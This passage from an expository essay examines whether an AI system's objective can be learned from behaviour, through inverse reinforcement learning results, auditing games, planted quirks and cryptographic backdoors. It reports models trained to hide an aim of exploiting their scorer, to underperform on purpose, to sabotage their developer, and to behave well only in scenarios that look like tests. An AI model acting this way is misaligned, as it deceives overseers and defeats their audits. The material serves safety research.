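mistakes, whatever tasks it meets. With ten components and ε at 0.1, the limit is about 1,065. They also prove that no method can avoid making a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d.

This guarantee covers behaviour, and the agent may never identify the reward. If the same task comes up every day, one demonstration teaches the agent all it needs, and it learns nothing more about what the person wants. The limit on the number of mistakes also doesn't restrict when they happen or how much harm they do. An agent that has handled 10,000 familiar tasks without a mistake may still make one on the first unfamiliar task. The proof is about mistakes that a person notices and corrects, so it provides little reassurance if a single mistake could be irreversible.

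### Two environments and a noisy agent

An optimal agent reveals only which action is best. An agent that sometimes takes worse actions can reveal more, if the observer knows how its mistakes arise. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an entropy-regularised agent, which gets a bonus for spreading its choices over several actions. It takes action a in state s with probability

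π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and then continuing optimally, V(s) is the value of the state, and λ is the weight of the bonus. The agent takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often.

Even complete knowledge of such a policy leaves the reward open. Cao and colleagues prove that one can pick any number v(s) as the value of each state, and exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and the observed policy:

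f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s), summed over the possible next states s′

Here T gives the transition probabilities and γ is the discount factor. The policy is hard to interpret because it mixes the immediate reward for an action with the value of the states it leads to, but a second environment can separate the two.

Suppose a robot at a junction can press a red button or a blue one. Red takes it to room X and blue takes it to room Y, and it then stays in that room for good. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.9. The robot presses red 88% of the time. The logarithm of the odds is about 2, so

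[f(red) − f(blue)] + 0.9 · [V(X) − V(Y)] = 2

Perhaps the reward is for pressing red, perhaps it is for being in room X, or perhaps it is a mixture. The experimenter now swaps the wires, so that red leads to Y and blue to X. If only the button mattered, the robot would still press red 88% of the time. If only the room mattered, it would press red 12% of the time. It actually presses red 73% of the time, which gives log odds of about 1:

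[f(red) − f(blue)] − 0.9 · [V(X) − V(Y)] = 1

Adding the equations shows that pressing red is worth 1.5 more than pressing blue. Subtracting them shows that room X is worth about 0.56 more than room Y, or 0.056 more per step. Both simple explanations were wrong, and no number of observations with the original wiring could have shown this.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors in one environment, identify the reward up to an added constant if they are different enough, which they call "value-distinguishing". The proof assumes that both agents are entropy-regularised, have the same reward and use a regularisation weight λ that the observer knows. The policy depends only on the ratio of the reward to λ, so an observer who doesn't know λ can't determine the reward's scale either.

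Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "different enough" into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, let T_a be the table of transition probabilities between states. They write the blocks

[ I − γ₁T¹_a   I − γ₂T²_a ]

for the two environments, where I is the identity matrix, and stack them for all the actions. The two environments identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of the resulting matrix, the number of independent equations it contains, is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

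The robot fails this test because the rank is 4, and with three states it should be 5. The robot leaves the junction after one step whichever button it presses, so a bonus for being there would never affect its choices. A third environment, in which one button keeps the robot where it is, would reveal such a bonus.

Most pairs of environments may do better than this one. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random cases with 18 states and five actions, and all of them passed. So did a grid of 100 cells in which the agent's moves went wrong at two different rates. In practice, the weak point is the model of the agent. If the robot pressed red 73% of the time partly out of habit, the calculation would still return precise but wrong numbers. Rolland and colleagues extend their results from entropy to a wider family of bonuses, but they leave open whether any of these describes real behaviour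 well.

### Rewards for things the agent cannot influence

Some rewards cannot be identified however many environments the observer tries. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is not identifiable from any number of agents if the state includes an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that the agent's actions do not affect.

Suppose the sluice controller's reward function includes a bonus for rain. The controller's actions don't affect how often it rains, so the bonus adds the same amount to every policy and never changes which one is best. An observer could watch the controller in a hundred valleys with different climates and still be unable to detect the bonus from its behaviour.

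Rolland and colleagues show that an observer can often predict what an agent will do in a new environment without identifying its reward. This works when watching the agent in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward, because any reward that fits the behaviour already observed then also produces optimal behaviour in the new environment. In a grid with wind, observing behaviour under four wind patterns was enough to find the best policy for any other pattern, although the reward remained unidentified.

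Rolland and colleagues found the same in an economic model of a firm that invests while its productivity rises and falls at random. Two versions of the model gave a rank of 552, but identifying the reward required 799. The observer could still predict the firm's behaviour in a third version, where the productivity shocks were 15 times as large as in the more volatile of the first two. When the researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, the first two versions identified it exactly. The assumption narrowed the class of candidate rewards, which made up for the information missing from the examples, as it does in teaching theory.

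These predictions concern environments where the agent still cannot control the exogenous variable. If an engineer connects the sluice controller to a cloud-seeding system, the bonus for rain starts to guide its actions. The same applies to anything an AI system cannot affect during training but might be able to affect later, such as its own computing budget or the decisions of the people who supervise it. To learn whether its objective covers those things, designers would have to put it in environments where it can affect them.

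### Bounds on behaviour elsewhere

An observer who can't predict exactly what an agent will do in an untested environment may still be able to say something useful about its behaviour there. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much. They assume that the agent acts as if it used a world model, a set of cause-and-effect relationships, to choose the decision with the highest expected utility. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, including the utility Y, which lies between 0 and 1, so the uncertainty is mainly about what the agent believes rather than what it wants.

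The central assumption is that the agent is grounded in its environment, meaning that its world model gives the correct probabilities for everything that follows from each possible decision there. This is plausible for an agent that has had a lot of practice in that environment. But two world models can both be correct about the training environment and disagree about what would happen if something in it changed.

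Bellot and colleagues define two degrees of predictability for an agent in a changed environment. The agent is weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision, because another decision is better under every world model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision except one.

Their Theorem 1 is about an intervention that fixes some variables at the values z, while the agent observes a context c. Take the training cases in which the agent made some decision d. Let p be the share of them with both the context c and the values z, let m be the average utility in that share, and let u be the share in which the variables did not have the values z. Let p\*, m\* and u\* be the same quantities for another decision, d\*. A grounded agent is weakly predictable if and only if some pair of decisions satisfies

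m · p / (p + u) − (m\* · p\* + u\*) / (p\* + u\*) > 0

Nobody observed how the cases counted in u and u\* would turn out under the intervention. The first fraction is calculated as if they would all turn out as badly as possible for d, and the second as if they would all turn out as well as possible for d\*. If d still does better, the agent will not choose d\*.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to maximise the share of patients who get well. Patients fall into five equally common types. The blood pressure reading, Z, is 1 for types 1 and 4 and 0 for the others.

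| Patient type | Z | Result of treatment 0 | Result of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ill | well |
| 2 | 0 | ill | well |
| 3 | 0 | well | ill |
| 4 | 1 | well | well |
| 5 | 0 | ill | ill |

The AI has learned these results correctly. The hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that sets Z to 1. Which treatment will it choose?

There is no context here, so both denominators equal 1 and the formula becomes simple. Let P₁ and P₀ stand for shares of the patients under treatments 1 and 0. The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0, in the AI's view, is

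P₁(Z = 1, well) + P₀(Z = 1, ill) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

and the smallest possible advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is

P₀(Z = 1, well) + P₁(Z = 1, ill) − 1 = 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8

Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Among the patients whose reading was already 1, treatment 1 cures both types and treatment 0 cures one, so treatment 1 leads by 0.2. The other 60% of patients could shift this by up to 0.6 in either direction, because the data don't show how they would respond with Z at 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit the table. In one, treatment 1 cures 80% of patients who take the drug and treatment 0 cures 20%. In the other, treatment 1 cures 40% and treatment 0 cures 80%.

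The observer has still narrowed the possible range of the AI's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. A firm prediction would need data from more patients like those in the new setting. If 90% of the training patients had had a reading of 1, the unseen cases could shift the comparison by at most 0.1, so a lead of 0.2 would have ruled out treatment 0.

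This supports the case for varied environments, and Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds tighten when the agent is grounded in several of them. But the observer has to know what will change. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, the data rule out nothing. Partial information helps a little. If the hospital knows that 90% of its new patients will have a reading of 1, but not why, the two figures are at least −0.55 and −1.

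The bounds also depend on knowing the agent's utility, which is in doubt when rival objectives fit the training data. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI that pursues its own notion of health instead of the measured one. Suppose that at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the measure are also healthy by the AI's notion. The two figures then fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions are related, both figures fall to −1, and behaviour in training does not constrain behaviour elsewhere. Observing the AI's behaviour cannot by itself show how the notions are related, because that is a fact about its objective.

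### Widening the training data

The theorems describe what an observer could infer from behaviour in several environments. A neural network trained in those environments only has to fit the examples, not make that inference. Varied training therefore helps by ruling out solutions that would fit a narrower set of examples.

Designers can vary training environments directly, for instance by moving the coin in some of a game's training levels. Some alignment researchers propose doing the same for language models, whose safety training consists largely of conversations and small tasks. They would add generated scenarios about the decisions that matter most, such as whether to evade human control, what to do with an opportunity to gain power, and how to reason about one's own goals. They would also vary details that should make no difference, such as the text's setting, length and style, so that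 the model doesn't rely on them.

More varied environments could help in the way that more varied examples help image recognition. A network that has learned to recognise forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four, because the new case lies between familiar ones. It may fail on a fork with two tines, or on a wooden one seen from below. Adding examples at the edges of the training data places some of these unfamiliar cases between known ones.

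The main objection is that nobody knows how to list the relevant dimensions. Tines are easy to count, but the possible inputs to a language model are long sequences of text with no natural order, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how far a new input lies from the training data. The number of dimensions is also a problem. If situations varied along 100 independent dimensions, extending the range of each by 10% would make the space about 14,000 times larger, and the same number of examples would cover it that much more thinly.

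Advocates of the proposal can answer that a teacher doesn't have to fill the space, because she needs only one example on which a rival objective differs from the target to eliminate it. This is a good answer for rivals she has thought of. If she suspects that a model has learned "be honest when someone can check" instead of "be honest", she can include cases where the model has reason to believe that nobody can check, as long as she knows the right answers herself. If a rival hasn't occurred to her, she doesn't know which dimension to vary, though random variation may still eliminate it by luck.

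A model may also be able to recognise artificial scenarios. If it can, the extra examples fit both "behave well" and "behave well in scenarios that look like tests". The designers have then widened the range of situations they can train on without adding any that would distinguish these two objectives.

### Situations that nobody can stage

Designers would most like to know what a system would do if it had real power and nobody could correct it, but they can't safely put it in that position. If they give up control, a bad result is the disaster that the test was meant to prevent. If they secretly keep control, the system is in a different situation, and it may be able to detect the difference.

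In Theorem 1, let z stand for the absence of oversight. If z never occurs in training, p is 0 and u is 1 for every decision, so the expression equals −1 whatever else the observer has seen, and she can't rule out any decision.

Designers can still bring tests closer to real use by building simulations that are hard to distinguish from reality, giving a system a small budget of real money, or letting it run for a day with less monitoring than usual. Santos-Grueiro's bound on how far behaviour can differ between testing and use gives a reason to try. Each such step makes new situations reachable and rules out the rival objectives that lead to misbehaviour in them. But an objective that leads to misbehaviour only when the power is real and the loss of control is permanent fits the results of all these tests.

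## The view that the objective must be found inside the system

If a system would misbehave only when it has real power and nobody can correct it, its designers cannot discover this by watching what it does in safe conditions. They need other evidence, such as a trained network's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

In teaching theory's terms, access to the internals adds a new kind of query. Until now, an example has paired a situation with what the system does there. The designer can now also ask for a weight, or for an activation in some situation. Two networks of the same design that behave differently in an unreachable situation must have different weights, because the weights determine the output for every input.

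Even a designer who can never separate the coin from the exit can read the two weights of the linear agent that learned to follow the exit, and work out that it will go to the exit when the objects are on opposite sides. Similarly, Brown and colleagues' tester needed only one query when she could ask for a robot's reward weights.

The designer of a large network can also read every weight, so in a sense she has already narrowed the version space to a single function. She has the evidence but still doesn't know what that function does in situations she can't produce, because billions of weights are harder to interpret than two.

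### A policy that people can read

One solution is to train systems that people can understand. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose policy was a decision tree from the start. One of their environments, DistShift, is a small grid with a goal and some lava. The agent sees a 3-by-3 patch of the grid, and each question in its tree is whether a particular object is in a particular cell. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves.

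The agent solved this task consistently. It scored 0.939 on average, close to a neural network's 0.951, so the problem was not visible in the scores. But the tree amounted to two rules: keep an empty cell on the left, which makes the agent follow the wall, and don't step into lava. The agent had not learned to look for the goal or to find a way around lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava to random positions, the agent got stuck, as they had expected from reading the tree. Agents with neural networks failed in the same way, but their designers would have needed well-chosen tests or other tools to discover this.

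"Follow the wall" and "go to the goal" led to the same actions in the only layout the agent had met. Reading the tree showed which rule the agent was following without testing it in a new layout. It also showed which features of the environment to vary, which designers otherwise don't know. This is the main difficulty in widening the training data. When Marton and colleagues retrained the agent on random layouts, the new tree included a rule for walking into the goal. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) reports that people could also correct wrong goals in Atari games by editing readable policies directly.

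DistShift is a very easy case, though. The researchers could produce the new layouts, so a behavioural test would also have exposed the problem. The trees in the study averaged only about 50 nodes, and that simplicity hurt their performance on harder tasks. In a simulated moon landing, the tree scored −57 and a neural network scored 241.

Designers could instead train a network and then fit a tree to its behaviour, but that tree may describe a different policy. On a pendulum-balancing task, Marton and colleagues' network scored −191, while two trees fitted to a network scored −1,251 and −854. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, explain that even a small copying error can lead the tree into situations it was not fitted on, where it may match the network poorly.

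### Looking for planted objectives

Researchers study large language models with tools that extract partial information, because nobody can write such a model as a tree of 50 questions. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers test these tools by planting an objective or a habit in a model and asking investigators to find it.

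In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described a model they had trained to pursue the aim of exploiting the program that scores its answers, and to conceal that aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The tools available included sparse autoencoders. In a different exercise, investigators who could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

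People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that can play it repeatedly. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it used these tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, or 42% when another program pooled findings from many runs. Its success depended heavily on tools for reading the model's internals and searching the training data. The figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic also used this game while developing it. Searching the training data also probably helps most when someone has planted the objective through that data.

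Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in copies of a language model with 70 billion parameters. Some copies learned a behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained the copies not to confess, either by showing them good refusals or by using a stronger method that also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method.

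The investigator was again an AI agent. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collected the responses, and none of them looked inside the model being investigated.

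Tools that read or altered activations helped less, and their effect depended on how the behaviour had been planted. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessions, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from demonstrations, they made almost no difference. Against the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by more than three percentage points on average. One tool, which pushed activations towards honesty, often made the models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

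The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An investigator can use internal evidence to test a hypothesis only after thinking of it.

The case for looking inside the system concerns behaviour that an investigator could not elicit in any conversation. Every behaviour planted in AuditBench appears in some conversation the investigator could start, so the success of black-box tools there doesn't refute that case.

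### The same habit, planted differently

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained small language models of about a billion parameters to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They then examined activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk, to test whether the quirk could be identified from them. The models almost never displayed it on such prompts, and an investigator who read ordinary samples of their output could rarely guess it.

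Investigators often identified the quirk, but their success rate depended heavily on how the model had acquired it. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted each one so that the models with a given quirk displayed it about equally often. They also copied quirks by training a different model on the responses of one that already had the quirk. The table shows how often an investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk.

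| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the quirk worked into the model's original training data | 10.8% |
| Copied from a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Copied from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Copied from a model trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |

The researchers changed the order of the training data for one quirk and found that it made little difference, so the gaps are probably not due to chance. The quirk was hard to find when it was part of the original training data, which is the most realistic of the direct methods. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that copies are hard to read because they learn from ordinary-looking responses instead of the unnatural texts that researchers write to plant a quirk. If so, the tools are partly detecting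 traces of how the quirk was planted.

The oracle also received the difference between the model's activations and those of the same model before it acquired the quirk. The tools generally did worse without such a reference, and an auditor may not have one, since many of the most advanced models have no natural counterpart to compare with.

These differences matter most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose an auditor starts with probability p that a model has a hidden objective, and her method finds such an objective with probability s if it is there and never raises a false alarm. After an unsuccessful search, the probability is

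P(hidden objective | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If p is 10% and s is 86.6%, the probability falls to 1.5%. That value of s is the success rate of AuditBench's best tool on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. If s is instead 5.6%, as in the last row of the table, the probability falls only to 9.5%. The auditor doesn't know s for an objective that arose naturally, so she doesn't know how reassured to be.

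A model that does not try to hide its objective is easier to audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an automated auditing agent to examine five models. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared the two benign ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

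A useful account of a system's objective should help us predict what the system will do when the situation changes. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to behaviour that no one had deliberately introduced.

The researchers began by collecting surprising responses from language models. In one case, a model's explanation of a function called randomNum(max, min) gave the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names caused the mistake, which occurred only once in 30 attempts when the researchers changed the names to a and b and left the arithmetic alone.

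Each such experiment produces a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it moved it by at most 15. They asked a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge the claims. They always gave it the original conversation, and in some conditions they also let it make up to five calls to a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language.

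None of the tools improved the language model's predictions. The result was the same for both main target models, with two other language models as predictors, and after extensive tuning of the tools. The tools did influence the answers, but they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor often enough to offset the cases where they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link from one to the other. The tool that produces descriptions in ordinary language mentioned such a link for only 0.6% of the true claims.

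Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same kinds of tool do better in auditing games. A planted quirk tends to appear in the activations as something out of place, such as a secret word that isn't in the prompt. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, and the investigator has to find out which part matters and how.

This result counts against reading an objective off the activations today, but the test has limits. It covers only three tools, all of which read activations, and the causal information may lie in the weights or in how the network's parts interact. The predictor could not alter the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. Anyone could also have tried all the edited prompts directly. The tools might be more useful where the conversation contains fewer clues,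 though Karvonen and colleagues regard failure in the easy cases as a bad sign for the hard ones.

Another response is that interpretability tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested a hypothesis. In each, a language model could have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

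Designers might also ask the system to explain itself. Friedl and colleagues' theorems show why training it to answer honestly is difficult. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models improved even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. But a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well, so the results gave no sign that the models were drawing on private knowledge of their own workings.

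### The same gap in the explainer

Many tools for reading a network are themselves products of learning from examples, so the problem they are supposed to solve can return. A probe, for instance, is a simple formula fitted to a network's activations to read off some piece of information. Suppose a network stores the coin's position in one activation, c, and the exit's position in another, e. A researcher wants a probe that reads the coin's position, and she fits it on the ten situations in which the coin lies at the exit. In all of them c equals e, so the formula

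reading = a · c + (1 − a) · e

is correct for every value of a. In situation (4, 7), the probe reads 4 if a is 1, 7 if a is 0, and 5.5 if a is one half. More examples from the same ten situations will never determine a. If she later uses this probe to check whether the agent is tracking the coin, its answer depends on a choice that her data did not settle.

A probe for dishonesty could fail in the way that Friedl and colleagues describe for honest reporting. If researchers fit it on lies they recognised, it may detect only lies that people would recognise.

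More elaborate explainers face this problem too. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that fits a decision tree to an agent's actions in sampled states and uses the tree to represent the agent's behaviour. In the ten coin situations, a tree with the rule "go to the coin" would perfectly match an agent that goes to the exit. Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, and Anthropic evaluates them in settings very unlike their training, such as finding misalignment introduced during a model's fine-tuning. An oracle's reliability in those settings depends on how it generalises, which is the same question it was meant to answer about the other model.

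Marton and colleagues' readable trees avoid this problem because the tree is the policy, and no second learner stands between it and the reader.

With an ordinary network, the researcher can set c to 4 and e to 7 by hand and watch where the agent goes, even if she has never managed to separate the two objects in the world. If the agent goes to 7, it follows the exit. This test works only if she has correctly identified c and e, perhaps by studying images of each object on its own, and only if the network responds to the altered activations as it would to the real situation. A network that has never been in such a state may follow neither object.

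Researchers can also check an explainer on systems where they know the answer, as the auditing games do. The explainer is then a learner tested on practice tasks before being relied on elsewhere, and Szablewski and colleagues found that success can transfer poorly even between models with the same quirk. An imperfect explainer can still be useful, because a bad objective goes unnoticed only if both the behavioural tests and the explainer miss it, and the two may fail in different cases. They are most likely to fail together when both rely on the same limited set of situations.

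### Networks built to resist inspection

Better tools also cannot detect hidden behaviour in every case. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, in certain constructed cases, no efficient inspection can tell a network with hidden behaviour from a normal one, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

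These constructions need an adversary who sets out to hide something, and ordinary training involves no such adversary. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares this kind of hidden behaviour with a system that behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. ARC considers it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the cryptographic constructions. But it points out that most trained networks are already largely unreadable, even though nobody tried to make them so. The theorem rules out a general guarantee from inspection, but gives little indication of how hard naturally trained networks are to inspect.

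Developers also know more than someone who receives a finished network. In ARC's construction, the adversary uses a secret key, and anyone with the key can easily detect the hidden behaviour. A developer can record the whole training process, and that record might help in a similar way to the key, although nobody has yet shown how to use it to find an objective.

ARC also considers the more modest goal of detecting whether the system is about to deviate on a given new input, rather than whether it has a bad objective. A defender with unlimited computing power can do this if deviations are rare enough compared with the complexity of the class of functions. She trains several new models on small samples of the system's behaviour and raises an alarm if the system's output differs from their majority vote. The new models are unlikely to have learned a rare deviation from so few examples.

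The proof assumes the input that triggers the deviation is chosen at random. A system that reasons about when to misbehave would not choose at random, and ARC doubts that the method would work on it. Training new models from scratch could also reproduce whatever gave the first model its objective, and the vote would then favour the misbehaviour.

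## Whether complete behaviour fixes an objective

So far, designers have known a system's behaviour in only some situations. If they knew what it would do in every situation, including those nobody can stage, would they know its objective?

If we assume the system acts optimally, its complete policy narrows the reward function to a class of functions that produce the same behaviour. The differences in scale and shaping within that class are harmless. Without the assumption of optimality, even a complete policy rules out no reward function.

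### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an AI system could learn what a person wants by watching her, given that people make systematic mistakes. They trace behaviour to two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

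Suppose the water is always high, and the person who operates the sluice gate can either open it or keep it shut. She opens it by day and keeps it shut at night. Most people would guess that she wants to prevent floods but dozes off at night. Other pairings of a goal with a way of acting on it fit her behaviour just as well. The last two columns show what an assistant would do if it acted on the goal in each pairing.

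| What she wants | How she chooses | Assistant by day | Assistant at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| To prevent floods | Well by day, but she dozes off at night | Open | Open |
| To do exactly what she does | Always takes the best action | Open | Shut |
| To do the opposite of what she does | Always takes the worst action | Shut | Open |
| To cause floods | Takes the worse action by day and dozes off at night | Shut | Shut |
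| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | Either | Either |

In the second row, the reward is 1 for the action she takes in each situation and 0 for the other. In the third row, the 1 becomes −1 and she chooses the lowest reward, so she acts in the same way. In the last row, the reward is always 0 and the planner outputs her policy whatever the reward. All five pairs predict her behaviour perfectly, but the assistant could end up with any of the four possible policies, depending on which pair it uses.

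Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The fixed rule in the last row is such a planner, since it would produce the same behaviour with any reward function in place of zero. They also cite an earlier theorem that if an assistant has no information about the reward, then whatever it does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. Here, tossing a coin in each situation would keep the loss to that half.

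Watching the operator at a hundred other gates would not necessarily help identify her objective. Amin and Singh could remove some of the ambiguity by varying the environment because they assumed that the agent behaved optimally in each one. Without that assumption, a fixed rule can explain whatever she does at the new gates.

### Why simplicity does not favour the sensible pair

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity does not eliminate the explanations that look contrived. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no pair that explains the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. The pairs in the second, third and last rows take only a few extra lines of code once we have the policy, so they are always close to the simplest possible.

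A reward function is often much shorter than the policy it explains, as "prevent floods" is shorter than a list of what to do at every water level. Even so, favouring short programs doesn't single out the sensible pair of planner and reward. A program only slightly longer than the one for that pair can work out the policy of someone who wants to prevent floods and dozes off at night, then output "she wants to do exactly that". Changing the goal from preventing floods to causing them, while keeping the behaviour the same, takes only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner.

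Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is much more complex than the policy, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair for those people would have to include the size of the bias in each case. If the sensible pair takes 100 bits more than the policy and a contrived pair takes only 20 more, a learner that halves a pair's probability for each extra bit favours the contrived pair by a factor of 2^80.

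This second argument is less secure than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, and their evidence is that people disagree about what is rational and nobody has found a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest code. The first argument works in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly, and it is enough to show that simplicity cannot single out the sensible pair.

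Identifying the objective requires further assumptions about the planner or the reward, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Three would be enough for the operator: she cares whether the gate is open, she wants the same thing by day and at night, and she makes more mistakes when she is tired. The second implies that one of her two choices is a mistake, and the third implies that it is the one at night. Under these assumptions, she wants the gate open. They are reasonable assumptions about a person, but her record of opening and shutting the gate doesn't support them over their alternatives.

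Stronger assumptions can lead the assistant to a false conclusion. If it assumes that she is fully rational, it concludes that she wants the gate shut at night. Assuming that she makes occasional random errors leads it to the same conclusion after enough nights, because her error is systematic. Some researchers instead model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer the person's preferences at the same time.

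### The objective as the best prediction

One response is that the five explanations of the operator do not differ on any fact. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes his criterion as purely behavioural, meaning that a system has goals and beliefs if attributing them lets us predict its actions reliably. Economists similarly derive a person's "revealed preferences" from her choices by assuming that she chooses rationally.

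Writers disagree about what the intentional stance implies about a system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system really is. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is good evidence that it is one. On either view, two systems that behave alike in every situation cannot differ in their objectives.

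Revealed preference is a poor account of the operator because it implies that she wants to keep the gate shut at night. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, failing to achieve an achievable goal does not imply wanting to fail. A defender of the as-if view can give a better account by looking at more of her behaviour. If she opens the gate whenever an alarm wakes her, "she wants to prevent floods but dozes off" briefly describes what she does in many situations, whereas "she wants to do exactly what she does" predicts nothing until we know what she does.

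But this advantage shrinks as our knowledge grows. With complete behaviour, there is nothing left to predict, and all the pairs in the table fit equally well. The defender then has to choose among them for convenience or accept that several are equally good. The second option appears in a footnote to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which suggests that several attributions of beliefs and goals might give the same predictions in every situation we care about, and that there may be no truth about which of them a system really has.

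In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a related point about how finely we describe a goal. A mouse in a maze might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement only shows how well a formal model fits the system. A complete policy would answer some of the paper's questions, such as whether the mouse would chase a replacement piece, because these are about what it would do in other situations. It would not settle others, such as how strongly the mouse must want cheese for that to count as a goal.

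On the as-if view, if the instance space contains every situation and the teacher can reach them all, a teaching set for the policy also teaches the objective, because there is no further fact to teach.

### The objective as something the system represents

Others think that an objective is part of how a system produces its behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective function it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything, so it is not an optimiser, though the person who designed it was. A neural network trained to play a game is also the result of optimisation, but it is an optimiser only if it runs such a search itself.

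Any system trivially optimises the objective of doing exactly what it does, which is the objective in the second row of the operator's table. The paper says that knowing a bottle cap optimises such an objective is neither interesting nor useful. The definition excludes this objective because the bottle cap runs no search that uses it.

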